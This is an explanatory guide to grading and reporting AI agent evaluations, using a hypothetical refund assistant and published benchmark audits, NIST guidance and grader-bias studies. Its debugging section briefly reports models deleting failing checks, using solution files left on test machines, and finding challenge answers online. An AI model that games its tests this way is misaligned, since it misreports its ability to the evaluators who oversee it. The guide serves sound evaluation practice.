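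A program can check whether the assistant paid €40 into the right account and give the same mark every time, but it checks only what its programmer thought of. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten benchmarks for AI agents and found flaws in how seven of them graded results. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the time. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted doing nothing as success. A test of the refund assistant would have the same fault if it treated "no money paid" as a correct refusal, because an assistant that had crashed would pass.

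Other tests were too easy to pass. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write correct low-level code for graphics chips, overestimated their success by 31 percentage points because its random test inputs left out too many cases. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which hidden assumptions about answer format made scores 5.3% too low.

An AI model can grade things that are hard to check with a program, such as whether an explanation gives the real reason for a refusal. It is also cheap, at about $0.001 to $0.015 per judgement in Soumik (2026), *Judging the Judges*, depending on the model and method. But a model can be a poor substitute for an expert, as the UK AI Security Institute found when experts rechecked its laboratory plans.

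For the refund assistant, it makes sense for a program to check amounts and accounts, a model to check the explanations, and people to grade a sample of everything and look for serious errors. Audits of two prominent benchmarks show that none of these graders is reliable enough to use unchecked.

### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

SWE-Bench Pro has models add features to existing software, then runs hidden tests on the resulting code. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark with faults of its own. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

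OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of those tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

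| Fault | What goes wrong | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They require details that the instructions don't mention, so working code fails | Too low |
| Underspecified instructions | They leave out a requirement that the tests enforce and that a model couldn't reasonably infer | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | They don't check the whole feature, so incomplete code passes | Too high |
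| Misleading instructions | They point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | Too low |

The engineers and the agents agreed less on what kind of fault a task had than on whether it had one. Their categories overlapped in 74% of cases, and the engineers often chose more than one category. The engineers named low-coverage tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The true number of broken tasks could be higher than either count, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

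If about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. It may also have failed other broken tasks even though its code worked, so an evaluator can't correct the scores by subtracting 30 points. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark and noted that many of the tests came from real software projects, whose developers had written them to check one change, not every valid way of making it.

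### GDPval's expert comparisons

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, relies mainly on human graders. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a revenue forecast or a legal document. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because experts could sometimes guess the author from the style and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

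This method suits work that has many good solutions, because the expert doesn't need an answer key. But it shows only which of two pieces of work is better, so the retailer would still need to know whether the better one was acceptable.

The researchers also built an automated grader from GPT-5. They scored each verdict as 1 if it favored the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it favored the professional's. They calculated agreement as 1 minus the difference between two verdicts' scores, averaged over the samples. Agreement was 65.7% between the automated grader and the experts, and 70.8% among the experts.

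The automated grader came within about five points of human agreement, but both figures are low, since two graders choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was lower on work by the more capable models from OpenAI, which also made the grader. The grader couldn't reliably assess 12 of the 220 tasks, for example because it lacked internet access or struggled with sounds other than speech, so Patwardhan and colleagues excluded them. They still recommend human experts for grading.

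### Why 90% agreement can be weak

Raw agreement is the share of outputs to which two graders give the same mark. Suppose a supervisor and an AI model each grade 100 of the refund assistant's outputs:

| | Supervisor: acceptable | Supervisor: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 89 | 9 | 98 |
| Model fails | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The model and the supervisor agree on 89 + 1 = 90 of the 100 outputs, or 90%. But the model caught only one of the ten unacceptable outputs. A program that passed everything would also agree with the supervisor 90% of the time.

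**Cohen's kappa** corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the table, both graders would accept an output by chance in 0.90 × 0.98 = 88.2% of cases and both would reject it in 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2%, so *p*ₑ is 0.884. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.884) / (1 − 0.884) = 0.14, a very low value. If half the outputs had been unacceptable and each grader had rejected half, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

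**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two graders. Its version for ordered scales can treat marks of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than marks of 1 and 2. That version also covers ordered verdicts like GDPval's, although Patwardhan and colleagues considered such statistics less directly applicable to GDPval because its verdicts are ordered.

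Correcting for chance agreement changes how good model graders look. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders with about 541,000 judgements. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, the small model Qwen 3 8B agreed with the labels 82.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.62. A grader could also do well on one benchmark and badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on a benchmark of human preferences and the second-lowest on one of objective correctness.

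Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all outputs get the same mark, which *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) calls the "kappa paradox". For example, if a grader passes 95% of acceptable outputs and 20% of unacceptable ones, its kappa is 0.75 when half the outputs are acceptable, 0.68 when 90% are and 0.22 when 99% are, although the grader is equally good in all three cases.

Some researchers therefore use other statistics. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which fall less when one mark is rare. But for the table above they are 0.80 and 0.89, which would make a grader that missed nine of ten errors look good. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that agreement is the wrong measure when the right answer is known, and recommends **Youden's J**. For the refund assistant, J is the share of acceptable outputs the grader passes minus the share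 of unacceptable outputs it passes. In the table, J is 89/90 − 9/10 = 0.09. For the better grader, J is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, regardless of what share of the outputs is acceptable.

The simplest solution is to publish the whole table, since readers can calculate any of these statistics from it.

### Biases of model graders

Random mistakes partly cancel out over many outputs, but a bias pushes the score in one direction. Research on length bias gives different results depending on the method. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most about 0.01) between difference in length and the grader's choice in ordinary pairs of answers. Soumik lengthened answers to almost three times their size without improving them, then calculated the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. The difference was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro,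 but −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the shorter version slightly more often. Length may therefore matter most when the answers are otherwise equally good.

Formatting had a stronger effect. When two answers had the same content, four of the five models that Soumik tested strongly preferred the one with headings, lists and bold type over the one in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The human sample is small, and newer models may behave differently. But a retailer whose customers read replies on a phone should check that its grader doesn't reward formatting those customers would find awkward.

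A grader that compares two answers may also favour one because of its position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B was nearly perfectly consistent when it regraded the same pairs (0.992 out of 1), but the first answer's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from the expected 50%. Repeating a test can't expose a bias that affects every run in the same way. The bias also depends on the test. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, the share was 12.5 points away from 50% in that study, but Soumik found almost no position bias in the same model when both answers were identical and the model was allowed to call a tie.

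Graders can favour their own outputs even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program could check, such as "no commas". When an output failed a criterion, some models were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 graded 97% of criteria correctly but was 20 times as likely to overlook its own failures as those of unrelated models. On HealthBench, self-preference raised one small model's score by almost 11 points out of 100 and GPT-5's by more than 4, compared with the majority vote of five other models. Some models, including Llama 4 Maverick, showed no self-preference on HealthBench.

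Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that researchers have overstated graders' preference for their own answers. A model that can't solve a problem is also likely to misjudge answers to it, whoever wrote them. To separate this effect from self-preference, they replaced the grader's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. When they reproduced four earlier studies, the grader's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half the results remained statistically significant.

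That study used pairs of answers and mostly older models, so it doesn't refute the results for individual criteria. Pombal and colleagues also grouped the outputs by how hard they were to grade, and the bias persisted in most groups for three of the four strongest models. Both studies support using a grader from a different model family than the system under test. A majority vote of several models reduces self-preference further but doesn't remove it.

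### Validating a model grader

Published results can help the retailer choose a grader, but the retailer still has to test that grader on its own assistant's outputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing the grader's marks with human judgements on a representative sample. For the refund assistant, such a sample includes every type of request, every language, and cases where the right decision is to escalate.

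Two supervisors should grade the sample independently, without seeing the model's marks, and then settle their disagreements. Their initial level of agreement is worth reporting. The retailer then compares the settled marks with the model's separately for each criterion, since a grader can be good at checking the decision but bad at judging the explanation.

Reading the disagreements usually suggests improvements to the grader's instructions. The retailer should revise the instructions using one part of the sample and measure the error rates on another, or it will adapt the instructions to the cases it has already seen. It should also record the exact model version and instructions, and repeat the validation whenever either changes.

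Norman and colleagues recommend running the grader at least three times on the same outputs and, if it compares pairs, swapping their order. Zhu and colleagues add that a grader should resist outputs designed to fool it. The retailer could test this by adding "This decision fully complies with the returns policy" to some wrong decisions and seeing whether the grader passes more of them.

The sample has to contain enough failures. If 10% of outputs are unacceptable, a random sample of 200 has about 20 failures, and each additional grader mistake on failures changes the measured error rate for them by five percentage points. The retailer could add failures from older versions of the assistant, though these may be easier to spot. It shouldn't simply add outputs that the grader has already failed, because this would make the grader look better at catching failures than it is.

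### Correcting for grader error

Once the retailer knows the grader's error rates, it can estimate the true share of acceptable outputs. Suppose the grader passes 95% of acceptable outputs and 20% of unacceptable ones. If the true share is θ, the grader's pass rate will be:

0.95 × θ + 0.20 × (1 − θ)

In the test, the grader passes 87.5% of the assistant's outputs. Solving for θ gives:

θ = (0.875 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.675 / 0.75 = 90%

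Counting the outputs confirms this. Of 1,000 outputs, 900 are acceptable, and the grader passes 855 of them. It also passes 20 of the 100 unacceptable ones, for a total of 875, or a raw score of 87.5%. That is below the retailer's pass mark, but the corrected estimate just reaches it.

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders and shows that the raw score can be wrong in either direction. This grader's score is too low when more than 80% of outputs are acceptable and too high when fewer than 80% are. If 60% were acceptable, it would pass 65%.

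### When the correction fails

**The grader has to be better than chance.** *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the grader must pass a larger share of acceptable outputs than of unacceptable ones. The correction divides by the difference between these shares, Youden's J, so a small J magnifies measurement errors.

**The measured error rates have to be accurate.** If the grader really passed 25% of unacceptable outputs instead of 20%, the corrected score would be (0.875 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) = 89.3%, and the assistant would fail. In a sample with 20 unacceptable outputs, a single output accounts for that five-point difference. The human marks also have to be right, since the correction treats them as the truth.

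**The grader's error rates for acceptable and for unacceptable outputs must each be the same in the test as in the validation sample.** The share of acceptable outputs can differ between the two, but the error rates may also change if a new version of the assistant makes subtler mistakes or explains wrong decisions more persuasively.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how using the same error rates for two models can distort a comparison between them. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen because it was much worse at judging Gemma's answers (J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen). Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened the false gap to 33 points. The retailer should therefore remeasure the error rates before comparing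 a new model with the old one.

Even when its assumptions hold, the correction may not be worth the effort. The retailer could instead use only the share of acceptable outputs in a random sample graded by people. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches with equal numbers of human marks. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of seven model graders was accurate enough to give a more precise result than the human marks alone. By their formula, the refund assistant's grader is not quite accurate enough either. It could still help the retailer find failures or compare small groups of requests with few human marks.

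PPI++ was the best of the methods Fiedler compared, but on the biology questions it still overstated Gemma's lead, estimating it at about 14 points. The method starts from the human marks and adjusts them by the difference between the grader's pass rates on the full test and on the human-graded sample, giving worse graders less weight. It needs human marks for each system, on outputs that are representative of the test.

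No correction can make up for a grader that misses rare errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model grader for agents that carry out transactions and found that the grader detected only about 20% of the kinds of problem that occurred. If the refund assistant's grader caught only 20% of serious errors and never raised a false alarm, a reported rate of 0.2% would mean a true rate of about 1%, and the assistant would fail its second pass mark. If the grader reported no serious errors, the corrected rate would also be zero, however many it had missed. The retailer therefore needs people to look for serious errors in a random sample that includes outputs the grader has passed.

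## Running a test so that others can repeat it

The retailer now has an exact metric and knows how often its graders are wrong. A second team could still get a different score on the same test, because the assistant's outputs also depend on conditions the metric doesn't specify. These include random choices inside the model and the memory of the computer running the test. Some of these conditions change a score by a point or two, and others by more than ten.

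### Random sampling and rounding

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can produce different answers. This is why Qwen3.8-27B, in tests by Li and colleagues, completed most tasks at least once but few of them every time. Princeton University warns in its comment to NIST that a single run can greatly overestimate or underestimate performance. Running every request several times and reporting how the results varied controls for this.

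A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At zero it always picks the most likely one, so repeating a prompt should give the same output. In practice outputs still vary, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, because of rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because the computer rounds down twice, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that choice.

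Graphics chips are not inherently random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and getting exactly the same result each time. But servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Willison (2025) explains in a summary of the work that the batch size changes with the load on the server, whatever kind of chip it uses. Customers can't see or control that load.

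*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs. After the engineers rewrote the calculations to add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. It also reports that the change slowed one job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the method into SGLang, a program for serving models. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that the method adds a fixed overhead, however few requests need repeatable answers.

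Only a team that runs the model itself can apply this fix. The retailer rents its model, so it has to spread repeated runs over several days and average them. It should also count how often the decision changes, since 80 differently worded answers could all grant the same refund. A team that can make outputs identical may still not want to, because customers will see variation that the fixed setup hides.

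### Prompts and the software around the model

Rewording a request can make an agent fail, and Princeton researchers told NIST that this problem is more widespread than the agency's draft guidance suggests. So a second team that rewrites the prompts from a description is running a different test.

Formatting mistakes can also go unnoticed. The National Fair Housing Alliance tested whether models steered home buyers by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that people who checked the raw data found faults that automated scoring had missed in the prompt templates, the fixed texts into which a program inserts each case.

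The evaluator should publish the exact text of every prompt, including its layout, so that others can repeat the test. For the refund assistant, the retailer's instructions are part of the system and should stay fixed during the test. Customers' wording varies in use, so it should vary in the test too. To measure how much wording affects the assistant's decisions, the evaluator can have someone rewrite a sample of requests in several ways and compare the results.

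The software around a model also affects its score, as GPT-5.4's higher score in OpenAI's product for clinicians showed. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks that agents complete through a computer's command line, with each model working through an agent program such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* explains that scores refer to a model and an agent program together because the program affects performance. The retailer should record the version of its own software and test every candidate model inside it.

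### Tools and computing limits

Agents that write and run code need a computer, and its limits become part of the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes what happened when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's setup stopped a task the moment it exceeded the recommended memory, while the leaderboard's setup tolerated brief excesses. Engineers then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with six levels of resources, including these three:

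| Resources | Tasks that hit an infrastructure error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Starting point |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the limit prevented many crashes but barely affected the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the agents began to solve tasks they couldn't solve before. On a task that involves fitting a statistical model, for example, some AI models begin by installing a large collection of standard software, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The limit therefore affects whether the test favors agents that use few resources or agents that make good use of plentiful ones.

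The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but did not test other companies' models rigorously. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, though they didn't measure by how much.

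Anthropic recommends stating two memory limits for each task: the amount the computer guarantees and the higher amount at which it stops the task. It advises choosing them so that scores at the two limits differ by no more than chance. Until test setups match, it also advises scepticism about leads of less than three points. That figure comes from coding tests. The refund assistant mostly looks up orders, so its scores probably depend less on memory than coding scores do, and its time limit is more likely to affect them.

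Tools need the same care. Live order records change, so the retailer should save a copy to let a second team reproduce the test. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes internet access as a particularly consequential setting, because a model may look up the answers.

### Changes to the grader and the model

Benchmarks change when their maintainers find mistakes. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Correcting them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking (the correlation between the old and new orders was 0.958). A buyer who only wanted the best agent could have used either version, but a buyer with a fixed pass mark might have rejected an agent on the old version and accepted it on the corrected one. The corrections covered instructions and test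 environments as well as graders, so changes to the graders account for only part of the rise.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers now number its versions so that other teams know what to redo after a change. In a version number such as 4.0.0, a change to the first number means that teams must run the agents again, for example because the tasks or resources changed. If the second number changes, they can keep the outputs but must regrade them. If the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

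If the grader is a rented model, its vendor may withdraw it and break the test, a risk that NFHA calls "endpoint volatility". Before switching graders, the retailer should have the old and new ones mark the same stored outputs, then validate the new one against human marks. Some differences between the two graders' marks will be noise, because a model grader can give the same output different marks on different runs.

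The vendor can also change the assistant's model without renaming it. It might store the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory, limit the model to shorter inputs, or introduce a fault in the serving software. The network's guide warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Outsiders can rarely measure the effect of a silent update because they can no longer run the old version.

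The retailer therefore has to prepare before the test. It can ask for a dated version that the vendor promises not to alter. It can also run the same 100 requests several times at the start of the test and again at the end. If the results at the start and end differ by more than repeated runs usually do, something has changed. A check this small would detect a serious fault but probably miss a shift of one or two points.

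### NIST AI 800-2

The draft guidance that Princeton and NFHA commented on is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's unit for testing advanced AI, released it on 30 January 2026. It is voluntary and mainly addresses technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or evaluate AI. Its nine practices fall into three stages:

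| Stage | Practice | In the test of the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Define and select | 1.1 Define the objectives | Decide what the result is for, such as a launch or a choice of vendor |
| Define and select | 1.2 Select benchmarks | Check whether any public test resembles the shop's requests |
| Implement and run | 2.1 Design the protocol | Fix the prompts, settings, limits and scoring |
| Implement and run | 2.2 Write the evaluation code | Give each version of the test program a number |
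| Implement and run | 2.3 Run the test and track results | Store each conversation with the settings that produced it |
| Implement and run | 2.4 Debug | Look for failures that the test caused |
| Analyse and report | 3.1 Analyse the results statistically | Calculate how uncertain the score is |
| Analyse and report | 3.2 Share details and data | Give another team the items, code and transcripts |
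| Analyse and report | 3.3 Report qualified claims | Limit the claim to this shop and this version of the assistant |

The wording of practice 2.2 here comes from the international network's guide, whose steps for running a test follow the same order.

Smith reports that the draft recommends automated benchmarks for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Benchmarks are less suitable where the judgement is subjective or a person takes part. The assistant's decisions fit the criteria for automated benchmarks better than its explanations do.

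Comments on the draft identify several gaps. The draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while Princeton University's researchers consider repeated runs a basic requirement. They are right about refunds, since a customer gets only one attempt. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that the draft doesn't cover when to retest a system after it changes. NFHA found that the highest-stakes decisions in its housing test came in the first stage, when the evaluator chooses what to measure. A team could follow all the later practices and still miss discrimination it hadn't chosen to measure.

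NIST accepted comments on the January draft of AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. In early December, NIST's list of CAISI's publications and news included no final version. The list doesn't appear to include the draft either, so the lack of a final version there is only weak evidence that NIST hasn't finished the document. An evaluator who cites AI 800-2 should give the draft's date.

### Eliciting capability and debugging

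The network completed its guide in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's notice *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide builds on the NIST draft and adds detail for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It doesn't fully cover agents, so a retailer whose assistant pays out money will also need other sources.

Capability elicitation means adjusting a test until it brings out the level of performance the evaluator wants to measure. A model may fail because the instructions were ambiguous, because it refused unnecessarily or because it had too little time to reason. The evaluator changes the prompt or the settings, observes the effect and tries again.

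Choosing the best of many prompts can make a score too high by luck, just as choosing among many metrics can. The network's guide calls tuning on the items used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into separate sets:

- an exploratory set of two to five items, which the evaluator reads closely to see how the model behaves
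- a tuning set of about 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set of the remaining 20–30%, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is finished

The retailer might split 1,000 requests into sets of 5, 745 and 250. These shares are only a rule of thumb. Each set needs to be large enough for its purpose, so a retailer that needs a precise final score could tune on fewer requests and keep more for the evaluation.

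The evaluator should record every change, the reason for it and its effect, including discarded settings. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a score followed two attempts or two hundred. Preregistration, which means agreeing on the approach before collecting any data, lets readers compare this record with the original plan. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations.

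Debugging means finding results that the test itself distorted. The guide recommends starting with small runs, reading transcripts and comparing early scores with the developer's published ones. A large discrepancy may mean that the provider is serving the model in a degraded state. Transcripts can show that a model misunderstood the instructions, gave a correct answer in the wrong format or remarked that it was in a test. For example, if the refund assistant wrote "40 EUR" and the test program accepted only "€40.00", the formatting difference would lower the score even though the amount was correct.

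Undeserved passes need the same attention. Models have deleted failing checks or found solution files left on the test computer. NIST had too many transcripts for people to read, so CAISI built a system in which AI models look for known ways of cheating. In 40 security challenges, NIST identified three cases in which GPT-5 succeeded with help from solutions it found online. The network advises validating these AI reviewers like any other model grader.

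Teams tend to look for bugs when a score disappoints them and stop when it improves. This pushes results upwards even if every correction is right. The retailer could avoid this by deciding in advance to read, say, 50 random passes and 50 random failures, whatever the score.

### Identical conditions or the best conditions for each model

A fair comparison seems to require the same prompt, settings and limits for every model. Identical conditions are easy to describe and repeat, and they prevent a company from tuning its own model while running its rivals' models with default settings.

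But the same conditions can suit one model better than another. A prompt that the retailer refined on its current model gives that model an advantage over any replacement. The configuration may also have lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The model sometimes exceeded its output limit, and the maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows longer outputs. They think the setting might have helped.

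The network separates how models produce outputs from how those outputs are graded. Graders and criteria should always be the same for every model, or the evaluator ends up comparing the grading instead of the models. How the models produce their outputs can differ, depending on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | Conditions for producing the outputs |
|---|---|
| Has the assistant changed since last month? | Identical to last month's |
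| How well will it serve customers? | Those that customers will meet |
| Which vendor's model should the shop rent? | The shop's own software and limits, with equal tuning effort for each model |
| What is the most that a model can do? | The best that the evaluator can find for each model |

Equal effort could mean the same number of prompt revisions or one day of an engineer's time for each model. Equal effort is harder to repeat than an identical prompt, because a better engineer would write better prompts in the same day. If the retailer publishes the final prompts, another team can at least rerun the test with them.

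If the budget allows, the evaluator should report both scores. If one model leads under identical conditions but loses once each has its own prompt, the retailer knows that the choice depends on whether it is willing to maintain a separate prompt. For a claim about danger, such as whether a model can help someone break into computers, identical conditions are the wrong choice because a determined attacker would look for the best prompt, and a low score from a poor one would give false reassurance.

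### A reporting checklist

Another team can rerun the test if the report includes the following:

| Record | What to include |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The claim under test, the metric's definition and the pass marks, with the date on which the team fixed them |
| Test items | The items or access to them, their version, how the team drew them and which it used for tuning |
| Model | The exact version, the provider, the dates of the runs and anything known about how the provider serves it |
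| Prompts | The full text and layout, including the retailer's instructions |
| Settings | Temperature and other sampling settings, reasoning effort and maximum output length |
| Surrounding software | Its name, its version and whether the safeguards were on |
| Tools and limits | Saved copies of data sources, internet access, memory, time and spending limits, and the rule for stopping |
| Attempts | Runs per item, retries and every case that the team repeated or excluded |
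| Graders | Versions, instructions and the table comparing their marks with human ones |
| Tuning and debugging | Settings tried and dropped, faults found and corrections made |
| Transcripts | Inputs, outputs, tool results and the grader's answers, with a label separating trial runs from the final one |

A good way to check the record is to have a colleague who didn't work on the test use it to rerun 20 requests. Every question the colleague has to ask points to something missing from the record.

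The retailer can't always publish the full test set. Refund conversations contain names, addresses and photographs of people's homes, and a public test set soon becomes useless if developers train on it. The retailer could publish the protocol with a few altered examples and let an auditor see the rest under a confidentiality agreement. The public would then have to trust the auditor, but that is better than trusting the retailer alone.

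The network doesn't say which of its practices a team with little money should put first. Storing complete transcripts is a strong candidate, since a team can write a better description later but can't recover an output it didn't save.

### When the model is no longer available

Once a vendor withdraws or changes a commercial model, nobody outside the company can repeat a test on the original version. A second team can't try a different wording, check whether more time would have helped, or run more attempts to see whether a rare error was a fluke. Publishing the code and prompts doesn't solve this. A team can, however, keep a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and run it again years later.

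Including an open model in a test can also help explain why a commercial model's score differs when the test is repeated. Suppose the retailer tests both and keeps a copy of the open model. If a second team gets the same score for the open model but a different one for the commercial model, the commercial model has probably changed. If both scores differ, the second team's setup is the more likely cause.

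With stored transcripts, another team can still recalculate the score, apply a corrected criterion or have better graders mark the old outputs. It can look for errors that the original criteria missed, which is how Princeton's researchers found the wrong charges and refunds in their customer-service tests. The accuracy scores alone would not have revealed them. A team can also give the old requests to a new model and have the same graders score both sets of outputs.

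Transcripts can't show what the assistant would have done with a different request. If a customer in the test never mentioned an injury, regrading the transcript won't show whether the assistant would have escalated the case. Transcripts also omit anything the team didn't log. If the assistant writes "I have refunded €40", the transcript is evidence of the payment only if the team also saved the payment system's response.

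## Calculating uncertainty and deciding whether a pass mark is met

The retailer tests the refund assistant on 200 requests. The assistant handles 184 acceptably (92%) and makes no serious errors. Both results meet the pass marks of at least 90% acceptable cases and under 1% with a serious error. But a different 200 requests would probably have given a slightly different score, and a second run on the same requests might too. Before accepting the assistant, the retailer needs to know how much of the result could be due to chance.

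### These items or the population behind them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the fixed items in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all potential items similar to those.

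Sometimes only performance on the fixed test items matters. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where a learner needs to know only those questions. The same is true when the retailer reruns stored cases to check whether an update broke anything. But when it decides whether to launch the assistant, it cares about requests that customers haven't sent yet.

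The average score estimates both quantities, but its uncertainty differs. Some of the variation comes from the model's randomness, which can change the result for a single item from run to run (within-item variance). The rest comes from differences in difficulty between items, which make the score depend on which ones the evaluator happened to draw (between-item variance). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how the two combine. With *n* items and *k* runs of each, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is:

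- for these items: √(within-item variance / (*n* × *k*))
- for the population: √((between-item variance + within-item variance / *k*) / *n*)

Suppose a system averages 90%, with a variance of 0.06 between items and 0.03 within items. The test has 200 items.

| Runs of each item | Standard error for these items | Standard error for the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(0.03 / 200) = 1.2 points | √(0.09 / 200) = 2.1 points |
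| 5 | √(0.006 / 200) = 0.5 points | √(0.066 / 200) = 1.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | √(0.06 / 200) = 1.7 points |

Running each request five times cuts the error for these 200 requests by more than half but barely reduces the error for the population. Even unlimited runs would leave a population error of 1.7 points, because the team would still have tested only 200 requests. If the team used the same 1,000 runs on 1,000 different requests, that error would fall to 0.9 points. Repeated runs are useful for measuring how consistent the assistant is.

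Miller warns against treating five runs of 200 items as 1,000 independent results. A team that did so would also calculate 0.9 points, half the correct figure of 1.8.

### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of the report, shows the results for GPQA-Diamond. The usual calculation divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. It gave valid error bars for generalized accuracy, but its error bars for benchmark accuracy were much wider than necessary.

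The choice of quantity can change the conclusion. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could then say that one model did better on these questions, but not that it would do better on similar ones.

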